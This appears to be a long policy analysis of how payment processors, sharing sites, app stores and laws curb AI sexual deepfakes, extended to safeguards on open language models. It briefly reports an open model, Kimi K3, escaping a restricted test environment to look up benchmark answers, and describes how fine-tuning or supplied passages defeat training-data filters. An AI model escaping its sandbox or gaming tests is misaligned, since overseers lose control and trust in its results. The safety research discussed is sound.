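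The processor left despite the April rules. On 20 May, Civitai gave users three days' notice in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) and urged them to buy annual memberships and bulk packs of Buzz before then. The processor stopped a day early, on 22 May. Civitai did not name it, and it was not necessarily Stripe, because the provider had changed in 2024. Some users asked why Civitai didn't reverse the April rules, since they had failed to keep the processor. Civitai answered that specialist processors, which accept riskier businesses, would not begin talks unless the rules stayed.

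Civitai banned depictions of real people the same day. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" that the site had to meet within the week. The ban even covered fan art of film characters who looked like the actors playing them.

Civitai had hoped to take cards again in June, but it relied on gift cards and various cryptocurrency payment methods through the summer. The number of users buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October, Civitai turned its safe-for-work view into a separate site with its own currency, which users could buy by card through Stripe. On both sites, users could no longer pay for sexual images with the free Buzz they earned through activity. Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) attributes the agreement with Stripe to better moderation, including software that detects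 celebrities.

### How the site has been paid since

Civitai still runs two sites, only one of which allows mature content. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) shows that the sites use different kinds of Buzz. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026) dates the current split to April 2026 and states that the mature site accepts only cryptocurrency. Sogni is not the best source, because it is a competitor that advertises its own card payments to Civitai's users, but the claim is consistent with the arrangement of October 2025.

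Since November 2026, uploaders have been able to give a model a different title, description and cover picture on each of Civitai's two sites. Civitai checks the text and picture on the safe site for mature content, but the model files are the same on both. A processor that inspects the safe site may therefore find a harmless page for a model that the other site presents as pornographic.

Civitai's business shrank in 2025, though probably by less than the drop in buyers suggests. Users who took Civitai's advice in May and bought a year's membership had less reason to buy Buzz in September. The content rules must also have put off some customers who would otherwise have found another way to pay. *Beyond the Peak* (2025), an analysis by a Civitai user, counts 6.15 million published images in March and 5.50 million in June, a fall of about 8% in the daily average, and attributes the fall to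 moderation. These counts exclude images that users kept private. Civitai seems to have lost many more buyers than users, although the two comparisons cover different months.

Civitai gave no revenue figures in these announcements, so outsiders can't tell whether it has recovered. It was still in business in November 2026 and was adding features every week. One feature lets users hire a creator to make a LoRA, and Civitai holds the Buzz payment until the customer accepts the work.

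### Was it the payment companies or the law?

Pressure from payment partners is the best explanation for why Civitai banned models of real people when it did and why the ban had no exceptions. The partners set the one-week deadline, and Civitai had publicly defended such models until then. Civitai also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became American law that week, and the EU's AI Act, but neither required the ban. The American act deals with published images, not models, and the AI Act did not yet prohibit undressing tools. Neither would have led a site to delete a LoRA that its uploader illustrated with ordinary portraits of an actor.

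However, that explanation rests on Civitai's account. Civitai had bad news for its users, which gave it a reason to blame someone else. It named neither the processor that left nor the ones it hoped to attract, so they have not confirmed the story. The payment companies may also have been responding to the same laws, or to the articles 404 Media had been publishing about the site since 2023. If they were responding to the laws, then the laws did contribute, but indirectly, because the payment companies were more worried about them than Civitai was.

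The payment companies' demands also changed. In January they wanted Civitai to remove all sexual content, and it refused. The specialist processors seem to have been willing to discuss pornography but not models of real people, and Civitai gave way on those models. The second demand was more useful to victims, because most NSFW content on the site did not depict real people.

### The same pressure on Tensor.Art

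After the ban, many uploaders moved their work to Tensor.Art, a rival model-sharing site with a tool for importing models from Civitai. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that on 11 July 2025 Tensor.Art announced it would restrict sexual content and models of celebrities within 72 hours. It also switched off the import tool. The company blamed "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations and regulatory authorities" and wrote that the controversy over real people on Civitai had spread to Tensor.Art through the imports.

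Tensor.Art called the measures temporary and promised to look for ways to restore the hidden content, so 404 Media could not tell how long they would last. Still, the episode shows an advantage of acting through payments. When one site changes its rules, its users can move to a competitor, but a card network's rules also apply to the competitor if it takes cards. In this case, they affected the competitor about seven weeks later.

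### How undressing services take money

Undressing services have more reason than Civitai did to hide their business from payment companies, but some have hidden very little of it. Bellingcat's *How to Get Started* (March 2024) used one such site to teach readers how to investigate online payments. The site's checkout page used code from Stripe, whose rules by then prohibited AI-generated pornography.

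Other services disguise what they sell. CBS News found that one large service's payment options included PayPal, credit cards and Google Pay. A researcher discovered that this service and others sent customers' payments through websites that pretended to sell flowers or photography lessons. In this practice, known as transaction laundering, a merchant with an acceptable business, or the appearance of one, processes card payments for somebody else. The bank and the card network see a payment coded as a flower purchase, so they don't apply the extra checks that a sexual service would attract.

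Payments also went through G2A, a large online marketplace for video games. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) reported that sellers there were collecting money for a well-known undressing service and listing the sales as downloadable gaming content. After Bellingcat alerted it to the sales, G2A quickly suspended the sellers and referred their accounts to the legal authorities. The service kept operating and was probably already using other payment routes.

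In August 2025, 47 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Apple Pay and Google Pay about synthetic NCII, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025). They asked how the companies identify deepfake tools and revoke their permission to take payments, according to Payments Dive, and sought a commitment to do more. The letter isn't binding, but it makes it harder for a payment company to claim ignorance if its logo later turns up on an undressing site.

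Some services don need these companies, since Telegram bots can use Telegram's own currency and any website can accept cryptocurrency. Civitai lost more than half its buyers over five months, which gives a rough idea of how many a service might lose by relying on these alternatives. But Civitai was a popular site whose customers had no need to hide what they were paying for. Ben might go to more trouble to pay than they did, or he might give up sooner. Nobody has measured how many buyers undressing services lose this way.

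### What happened to spam merchants

The best measurements of payment pressure come from an older trade, the sale of counterfeit drugs, watches and software through spam. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected three months of spam, followed the links to the shops and made more than a hundred purchases to see which banks received the money. The sellers used huge numbers of web addresses and could replace a lost one cheaply, while three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Few banks would accept such merchants, and opening a new account took time and money, so losing a bank hurt a seller far more than losing a website.

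*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how investigators for the owners of counterfeited brands bought something from a seller, identified the seller's bank and complained to the card network, which could make the bank close the account. Where brand owners kept complaining, some sellers lost their card payments for long periods. The sellers responded by looking for new banks and by screening out customers who might be investigators, which also turned away some real customers.

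The same method would work for undressing websites. A test buyer could upload an AI-generated picture, as researchers have done with apps. Even if a site routed its payments through a fake flower shop, the payment record would still identify the bank. But no published study has traced the banks behind a large sample of these services, so it is unknown whether a few banks handle most of the money.

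The comparison with spam merchants does not hold at all for Adam, who wants pictures of an actress and runs the software at home. A spam merchant can't stay in business without card payments, but Adam downloads his LoRA for free, and volunteers uploaded the copies that 404 Media found on Hugging Face. Pressure from payment processors could affect Adam's LoRA only because Civitai, which hosted it, needed income from other users. That pressure has much less effect on an archive run by hobbyists, and none on a file already on his computer.

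The comparison with spam merchants is imperfect even for undressing websites. Some of these sites show a nude result for free, so Ben may get his picture without paying, although the operator still needs other customers to pay for the computers. Spam merchants also faced drug and software companies, which can pay for test purchases month after month because each counterfeit sale threatens their income. Ben's colleague has no such budget and may not know that the picture exists, so a regulator or charity would have to make the test purchases for her.

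### Who should decide what people can pay for

Payment companies are a convenient point of control partly because they don't have to explain their decisions. A court would have to give reasons for closing Civitai, and Civitai could appeal. Civitai's payment processor left without warning a day before the announced date. If Civitai describes the demand to remove all NSFW content correctly, meeting it would have meant deleting a large amount of lawful material to deal with the content that harms real people.

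Sex workers have faced such decisions for much longer. Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, told 404 Media that nearly a quarter of the workers and businesses in its 2023 survey said Stripe had banned them. Those who had been banned may have been more likely to respond, which would inflate the figure, but Stabile thought it was too low because most sex workers avoid Stripe from the start. Those who lose an ordinary processor end up with specialist processors that take a much larger share of their income.

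Enforcement has also been erratic. In early 2024 Stripe dropped a wishlist site that sex workers used to receive gifts, although the site allowed no nudity, while still serving Civitai. Performers whose pictures had been used to train some of the pornographic models on Civitai could not use Stripe, which took a cut of Civitai's income. A year later the pressure from payment companies spread to video games. In *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, 404 Media objected to the removal of lawful games from the online store Itch.io but acknowledged that people had used the models on Civitai to cause real harm.

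Hany Farid, an image forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that people should be asking why card companies and web hosts "support and profit from these services" at all. A processor that takes a fee from an undressing site is already involved, and nobody's freedom of expression depends on the processor continuing to serve the site. This argument is persuasive for a service whose purpose is to undress strangers, but much weaker for a site where most of the sexual content shows nobody real.

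Payment companies could address much of the objection with a narrower rule, refusing services that make sexual images of real people without proof of consent but allowing other adult content. The EU's new ban gives them a legal definition to work from, so they would have less to decide themselves. They would still need to check what each merchant does and let merchants appeal if misjudged.

Broad pressure also risks pushing sites to reorganise so that they don't depend on any payment company. In the post announcing its return to card payments, Civitai described a plan to let anyone run an independent version of the site with its own rules, so that neither a processor nor a government could shut it down. Civitai scans uploads for CSAM and looks for celebrities' faces, but the operators of independent versions might do neither.

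## Comparing the points of intervention

A developer, a model-sharing site, an app store and a payment company can each make abuse harder, but mostly for different people. Apple removing an app would hardly affect Adam, who runs the software at home, while Ben, who relies on apps and websites, may never have heard of Civitai.

| Link | Whom a measure reaches | How people get round it | Can it start after release? | Cost to lawful use | Evidence |
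|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everyone who uses the model, at home or through an app | Fine-tune it, or use an older model | No, only for the next model | Worse pictures of some harmless subjects | Mixed: far fewer sexual fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion 2.x, but brief fine-tuning undid most of the effect of child filtering |
| Model-sharing sites | People who download files, like Adam | Find copies on an archive site, or train a new LoRA | Yes | A ban on real people also removes satire and portraits | Good on models (Civitai deleted at least 50,000), none on images |
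| Undressing websites | People who upload a photograph, like Ben | Use another site, or the same one at a new address | Yes | Low for specialised sites, higher if a ban also covers general image editors | Weak: some sites closed, but nine of ten large ones were still reachable on the first day of the EU ban |
| App stores | Phone users, including children | Disguise the app, or use a website | Yes, but installed apps often keep working | Moderate, because many of the apps are ordinary photo editors | Good on removals, none on how often apps return |
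| Payments | Customers who pay by card | Pay in cryptocurrency, or through a disguised merchant | Yes | High if processors refuse all sexual content | One well-documented case: Civitai lost more than half its buyers |

Only a change to the weights can affect both Adam and Ben, and only if Ben's app runs that model. It has to be made before the model is public. Companies can act at the other four links at any time, but they have to keep acting because operators and uploaders replace what they lose.

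Nobody has counted abusive images before and after any of these measures, so the last column can't show which link prevents the most abuse.

### A formula for what one measure prevents

Three numbers determine how much abuse a measure prevents:

share of all abuse prevented = *s* × *b* × (1 − *d*)

Here *s* is the share of all abuse that goes through the route, *b* is the fraction of it that the measure blocks, and *d* is the fraction of blocked users who switch to another route and carry on. The last of these is displacement. All the numbers in this example are invented:

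| Measure | *s* | *b* | 1 − *d* | Abuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against apps, if four in ten blocked users switch | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 21% |
| Against apps, if nine in ten switch | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.5% |
| Against model-sharing sites, if seven in ten switch | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.4% |

With these figures, acting against apps prevents about four times as much abuse as acting against sharing sites if 40% of blocked app users switch. If more than about 85% switch, acting against sharing sites prevents more, although those sites account for far less of the abuse.

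No one knows the real value of *d* for any link. The closest evidence is 404 Media's finding that about a tenth of the models Civitai deleted had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months, but that counts files rather than people, and one popular file could serve everyone who used to visit Civitai. The fall in the number of Civitai's buyers doesn't show whether the people who stopped paying also stopped making pictures. To measure *d*, researchers would have to follow the same users before and after a ban, and only the companies have the data for that.

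The formula also assumes that people who switch do as much harm as before, but they may do more. Ding and colleagues recount that after Reddit banned its face-swap forum in February 2018, many members moved to a dedicated site for sexual deepfakes, where they could get technical help as well as pictures. The Reddit forum had just over 90,000 subscribers, and the dedicated site had more than 650,000 users by the time it closed in May 2025. The ban didn't cause all of that growth, since the tools became much easier to use in those seven years, but it did send people to a place with more expertise.

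The result also depends on whether *s* counts images or victims. One producer on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied made 780 items, while someone like Ben may make only one. Counting images therefore gives more weight to skilled users and the sites that supply them, while counting victims probably gives more weight to apps.

### Do safeguards matter once an unsafe model is public?

Some people argue that making new models safe achieves little when unsafe ones are already on thousands of computers. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. The history of Stable Diffusion partly supports it, though, because most people who modified the model kept using the unfiltered 1.x versions after Stability AI released a filtered one.

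The argument is much weaker for things that no public model can do yet. Stability AI built the 1.x models for still pictures, and people who wanted convincing video had to wait for later models such as Wan. The release of an unsafe image model in 2022 therefore didn't determine how easy it would be to make abusive videos in 2025. Alibaba could still affect that when it trained Wan, and the next developer will have a similar opportunity.

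Kamachee and colleagues mainly rely on a different reply. They accept that a determined person will get round any safeguard, but argue that many offenders are teenagers with little skill, whom a small obstacle may be enough to stop. They also expect safeguards to help indirectly, by preventing some accidental harm, helping to keep undressing tools from seeming normal, and making it easier to write laws against deliberate circumvention, because someone who has removed a safeguard can hardly claim not to have known what the model could do.

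The Grok affair is probably the best evidence that the ease of using a tool affects how much people misuse it, although Kamachee and colleagues mention it only to show that people also misuse closed models. By December 2025 anyone could already sexualise a photograph by installing free software or finding an undressing site. Yet when X users could get a picture by typing a reply, Grok produced up to 7,751 sexualised images in an hour, which suggests that the existing tools had not met the demand.

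Ease of use was only one cause. Grok posted its pictures publicly, so users could humiliate the woman in front of an audience, and many of the pictures showed bikinis rather than nudity. But many of these users had probably never bothered with the older tools, and some would probably stop if making the pictures became difficult again.

### How well the piracy comparison fits

Kamachee and colleagues take their evidence from online piracy. They cite a 2023 study by Smith, which found that sales of legal content rose by 11% to 14% when search engines removed links to pirated copies. They also cite Danaher's 2017 finding that people moved towards legal sources when search engines ranked pirate sites lower.

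In both trades, a few skilled people supply many casual ones, and nobody can delete every copy. Search engines also matter in both. They brought a quarter of visits to the ten busiest undressing websites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey. Ding and colleagues describe a test in which the researcher Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 Google searches about 100 public figures. When she added "deepfake" to the name, more than 99% of the searches brought up a sexual deepfake site on the first page. Search engines could therefore do much more than they did then. The table above omits them because hardly anyone has studied what happens when they act against these sites.

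The comparison with piracy is weaker on what blocked users do next. Someone who can't find a pirated film can pay for the same film. Ben has no lawful way to get a nude picture of his colleague, so he may keep looking for longer than a film fan would. Or he may give up sooner. The three people who told Mink and colleagues that they had made NCII mentioned motives such as boredom and curiosity, and someone with those motives may stop after an hour of failed searches. We can't tell from the piracy studies which is more common.

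They don't provide a value for *d* either. If 100 people buy a film, another 100 pirate it, and sales then rise by 12%, twelve of the pirates have started to pay, or about one in eight. If there were 300 pirates, it is one in 25. The sales figures also don't show how many of the remaining pirates found another copy and how many gave up on the film, and the formula requires that split.

A film company gains a little from every pirate who gives up, and having fewer casual offenders would similarly help victims as a group. But a particular woman is not much safer if the one person who wants to humiliate her is persistent or knows a forum where a stranger will make the picture for him. The piracy evidence supports the claim that small obstacles change what casual users do, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be here.

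### Acting on several links at once

In February 2026 Ding and colleagues described current efforts as a game of "whack-a-mole", in which a company or a court removes one image, model or app and another takes its place. They blame this partly on people working separately on different technologies and using different words for them. Their map is meant to give everyone the same picture. It sorts 11 technologies by the part each plays:

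- **Creation:** training datasets, models, and the interfaces through which people use the models.
- **Distribution:** the social networks, messaging services and dedicated sites where people share the images.
- **Discovery:** deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores.
- **Infrastructure:** developer platforms, which include Civitai and Hugging Face, and critical service providers such as cloud hosts and login services.
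- **Monetisation:** payment processors.

The map helps identify measures that leave an obvious workaround. When X limited Grok's replies to paying subscribers in January 2026, free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and phone app. The map also shows where one company can put pressure on another. Apple can't change xAI's model, but xAI needs Apple to reach iPhone users. Ding and colleagues cite an NBC News report from April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes.

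A little-known supplier can matter more than a famous one. The deepfake site with 650,000 users closed after a service provider it did not name permanently cut it off. The site also said it had lost data, so the provider's decision may not have been the only reason.

The formula makes the case for combining measures more exact. In the invented example, a measure against apps blocks 35% of all abuse. If nine in ten of the blocked users switch, 31.5% of all abuse continues elsewhere, so the measure prevents only 3.5%. Suppose those who switch all go to undressing websites, where a second measure blocks half of them and those people give up. The second measure prevents another 15.75%, bringing the total to about 19%, not counting its effect on people who already used the websites. If only four in ten switch, the second measure adds 7%. Acting on several links is therefore most valuable when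 displacement is high and a single measure looks like a failure.

The calculation is optimistic because some people blocked twice would try a third route. Each added measure also brings its own drawbacks. A broad payment ban harms lawful businesses just as much when an app store is also acting, so it makes sense to add the narrower measures first.

Ding and colleagues' map records which technologies are connected but not how strongly, so it can't show which combination of interventions would work best. They know of no study of the connection between models and undressing apps, so nobody can predict how much a safer model would change what the apps produce. They suggest tracing how Civitai's ban on depicting real people affected the number of models that make sexual images and, in turn, the number of apps in the app stores.

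American law focuses on the people at the end of the supply chain. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws from 44 states and found that only five explicitly target technology companies, while most of the others punish individuals who make, request or share the images. Tennessee and Arkansas both have laws aimed at tools. Tennessee's covers technology designed to create the illegal material, so it could apply to an undressing app that nobody has used yet, while Arkansas's applies only after someone has used the technology to make an illegal image. A general-purpose base model would probably fall outside Tennessee's law, because its developer designed it for something else, but could fall under Arkansas's.

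According to Ding and colleagues, Minnesota's newer ban covers websites, apps and other services that let people undress someone in a picture, but not the models themselves. In July 2026 xAI sued to block the ban as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), a critic of both xAI and undressing apps, thinks the company has a good case because the law is "ridiculously overbroad". If the court agrees, other states may become more cautious about regulating tools.

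### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act applies once an image exists, whether it came from a LoRA, an undressing app or Grok. An abuser can't escape it by switching tools, but can still publish elsewhere.

The Act's criminal part took effect in May 2025. Under the conditions it sets, someone who publishes a realistic sexual fake can go to prison for up to two years if it shows an adult who did not consent, or three if it shows a minor. It is also a crime to threaten publication in order to intimidate or extort someone, with a maximum of 18 months for a fake of an adult. This is the only part of the Act that can apply before anyone publishes anything. A court must also order the offender to pay restitution and forfeit any property used in the crime, which could include Adam's computer if he posted what he made.

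Platforms had another year to prepare, and since 19 May 2026 they have had to offer a way to request removal. The victim, or someone acting for her, sends a signed request that identifies the picture and states in good faith that she did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The duty covers public websites and apps that mainly carry content from their users, as well as any that publish NCII as a regular part of their business.

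Under the Take It Down Act, a platform risks a penalty for keeping an unlawful picture but is not liable for removing a lawful one in good faith. The Act also gives the person who posted the picture no procedure for objecting. A cautious company will therefore delete when in doubt. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that NCII is a serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". That is a strong phrase for a law with such a short record, and justifying it would take data on wrongful removals. But the law does give platforms a reason to delete too much, and someone could abuse that to get rid of a picture they merely dislike.

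### Enforcement so far

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the platforms' duties. On the day those duties took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a complaints website and announced that it had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, Apple, Reddit and X, to remind them of the deadline. A day later it warned 12 companies that offer undressing tools. Penalties can reach up to $53,088 per violation.

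The warnings threaten these companies less than they appear to. In its template for the letter, the FTC (2026) treats the recipient as a covered platform and objects that victims have no way to request the removal of images, but it doesn't object to the undressing tool itself. A company could apparently resolve the specific complaint by adding a request form to its website, and keep offering the tool. Some operators might also dispute that the Act covers them if they only send each picture to the customer who ordered it and never publish it. The FTC wrote that the letter was not a formal finding.

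None of these steps was a fine or a lawsuit. In September the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The number of complaints and the share of pictures that platforms remove in time would be better measures of whether the Act works than the number of letters.

Prosecutors have made more progress. The news site Court Watch found that by July 2026 the Justice Department had won three cases involving undressed or otherwise manipulated pictures, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026). Each offender had targeted several women. Court Watch doubts that the law will be as effective against someone who makes a picture of one former girlfriend or colleague.

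The first person convicted under the Act, a 38-year-old man from Ohio, received a 15-year sentence in September. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that he had stalked and threatened women, made sexual fakes of them and of boys from his community, and posted more than 700 images to a site for child sexual abuse. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse. Since the Act allows at most two or three years for an offence, most of the sentence presumably reflects those other crimes. The case shows that prosecutors can use the Act against an extreme offender whom they could have imprisoned anyway, but not what would happen to Ben.

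In June the Justice Department also seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women, as TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports. A seizure removes a whole collection at once, so victims don't have to find and report each picture. But people who downloaded the pictures can repost them elsewhere.

### What the Act leaves untouched

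Because the Act covers images and not tools, an actress can use it to have a sexual fake of her removed from Civitai's gallery, but apparently not to have a LoRA of her deleted. The Act also places no duties on app stores, payment companies or developers for the undressing tools they list, process payments for or supply.

Removal also depends on the victim finding the picture. If Ben posts his fake on X, his colleague can have it removed once she knows about it. If he emails it to friends, no platform has to remove it, because the Act excludes email, although sending it may be a crime. If he crops the picture and posts it again, it is no longer an identical copy, so she may have to send another request.

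Unlike some state laws, the Act doesn't punish Ben if he keeps the picture to himself and threatens nobody. The Constitution may limit laws against private possession. In August 2026, according to Cole, a federal appeals court panel held that the First Amendment protects having AI-generated child abuse images at home if they don't depict a real child. A picture of Ben's colleague harms an identifiable person, so a court could well treat it differently.

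## What carries over to more capable open models

Most measures against abusive images hinder people who want a fake nude of a colleague but won't learn to run a model themselves. Developers also publish the weights of language models, which can write software and answer questions about biology. Many of these measures would not affect someone who uses a language model to break into a hospital's computers or make a dangerous virus, because that person doesn't need an app store and may never pay anyone by card.

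### Four features of the image case

Companies have some power over image abuse because many offenders have little skill and may give up when a tool becomes harder to find. These offenders rely on interfaces that need only a photograph and a click. The interfaces are run for profit, so they depend on advertisers, hosts and payment companies. The harm is also spread over a huge number of separate acts, so a measure that prevents a third of them prevents roughly a third of the harm.

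| Feature | Sexual images | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders with little skill | Many | Many in everyday crime, few in the most damaging attacks | Few who could do the laboratory work |
| Reliance on an easy interface | High for Ben, low for people who run models at home | Low for skilled attackers | Low |
| Commercial sellers | Undressing services | Some | Probably none |
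| Damage from one success | Severe, usually for one person | From one stolen account to a whole hospital | Possibly a great many deaths |

Cyberattacks fall between the other two. Much online crime is repetitive work by people with modest skills, and the image case may be a fair guide to how they would behave. But *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) also lists state-sponsored groups among the attackers, and the lack of a ready-made app would hardly delay them.

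Some harm may not involve an offender. In August 2026, Kimi K3, an open language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Tech Policy Press argues that even the ordinary use of open models poses significant and foreseeable risks. Bans on apps and sellers target people with bad intentions, so they would do nothing about harm that involves no offender.

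### When one success is enough

The share of abuse that a measure prevents is a sensible way to judge it for images, but not for a disaster that only has to happen once. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people want to do harm, and ten of them are skilled. An obstacle, such as the closure of an easy-to-use website, stops 900 of the 990 unskilled people. If the harm is an attack, each skilled person has a 5% chance of carrying it out.

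| Kind of harm | Without the obstacle | With the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Each person makes one abusive image | 1,000 images | 100 images |
| An attack, if the unskilled have no chance of success | 40% chance of at least one | 40% |
| An attack, if the model gives each unskilled person a 0.5% chance | 99.6% | 62% |

If each of ten skilled people has a 5% chance of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. An obstacle doesn't lower that chance by stopping people who would have failed anyway. If the model gives beginners even a small chance of succeeding, the obstacle matters a great deal, but the remaining risk is still higher than it would be without the model's help.

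The value of downstream measures therefore depends partly on how much a model helps beginners. In 2025 Anthropic tightened the protections on Claude Opus 4, a closed model, because the company "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction.

### Judging a model by the risk it adds

Kapoor and colleagues judge open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older tools such as web search. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but so can Wikipedia. To estimate marginal risk, a researcher has to identify the threat and the people behind it, then establish how much of it already happens and what defences exist. The researcher then looks for evidence that open models make it worse, asks how easily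 the defences could adapt, and states any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six left out at least one of these steps.

They also applied the method to two threats. For NCII, they found a considerable marginal risk, because a fine-tune can depict a particular person and a beginner can use it once it is shared. They thought stopping the spread of base models that run on a phone or laptop was generally not feasible, but that a crackdown on fine-tunes made for abuse was "feasible and warranted". Civitai banned models of real people 15 months later.

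Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models pose a low marginal risk in the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had automated tools, and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model this way. Defenders could also use the same models to find and fix the flaws first.

This is a strong argument for defences that work whether an attacker has an open model, a closed model or no model, as patching a server does against hackers. On biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which language models did not give people significantly better access to the necessary information than the internet did. They suggest that information may not be the main obstacle, and that stronger defences may be available at later stages. If they are right, withholding a model provides very little protection and loses the benefits it would bring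 to research and competition.

For image abuse, "downstream" mostly refers to the companies between the model and the user, while for a cyberattack or a virus it refers to defences at the target or in the physical world, such as software updates and controls on laboratory materials. Someone can accept the argument for patching servers and still doubt that app stores or payment companies would help much.

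The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues stated that it assumes defenders will keep better access to the best tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that open models trailed closed ones at offensive hacking by four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders with access to the best closed models therefore still have an advantage, but it lasts only a few months.

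Marginal risk also depends on what a model is compared with. If each new open model is compared only with the one before it, every release adds a little risk and none looks dangerous, although the total increase may be large. The framework allows for several comparisons but can't show which is right. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't determine whether to release a model, since it doesn't assess the benefits and can't account for unforeseen risks.

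### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a language model

Casper and colleagues put more emphasis on what developers can do before release, while they still control the model. The paper lists 16 unsolved technical problems in training data, training methods, testing, deployment and the monitoring of published models, and describes the field as in its infancy.

Casper also uses image abuse as evidence about open models in general. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, he says that people who make CSAM prefer open models because the models run offline, where hardly anyone can moderate or detect what they do. That shows how offenders benefit from openness, but not how much a language model would help someone make a weapon, or whether a developer could prevent it.

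The best evidence that a developer can do so comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they removed biology text that someone might misuse from the training data.

The filter had two stages. First, software checked every document against a list of terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92% of the documents it checked contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. A second program, trained on almost 200,000 examples, could check the rest and restore the harmless ones. The stricter version skipped this second check and discarded every document with two or more of the terms. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing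 power needed for training.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

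The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of the best, circuit breaking, quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia articles. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same articles did not affect their knowledge of risky biology.

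This looks like the opposite of the result for image models, where a brief fine-tune undid most of a filter's effect. A likely reason is that an image model can draw an unfamiliar character by combining shapes and colours it can already produce, whereas expert biology consists of thousands of separate facts that a fine-tune has to teach. Filtering may therefore work better when a capability depends on many separate facts than when it only requires new combinations of familiar things.

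The result is less reassuring when the attacker has money. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which might cost around a hundred dollars to rent, and used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. A government could spend thousands of times as much. O'Brien and colleagues tested a larger amount of hostile fine-tuning than the earlier studies they compared, but the experiment doesn't show how much fine-tuning would break the defence.

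A simpler way around the filter is also to give the model a passage that contains the answer, as a search tool might. The filtered models did well when the researchers did this. Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using such passages, so it complements filtering, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage at the same time. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the passage could read it without the model. That is fair for a single fact, but less convincing for a project that requires understanding and connecting many papers, where a beginner would most need help.

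### Moonshot removes hacking material

Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much more capable model announced in October 2026. It is a version of Kimi K3 with extensive further training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to exploit software flaws rising as this training went on. The company traced the increase to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the general programming tasks.

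Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained on all the data. In its in-house test, the model received a program's source code, a working copy of it and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to exploit the flaw to run its own code. The programs included the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
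| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But further training had raised the score by 57 points, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, an attacker would need six attempts instead of four for a 95% chance of success. Real tasks vary more than that, but an extra attempt or two is not much of an obstacle for software that can keep trying.

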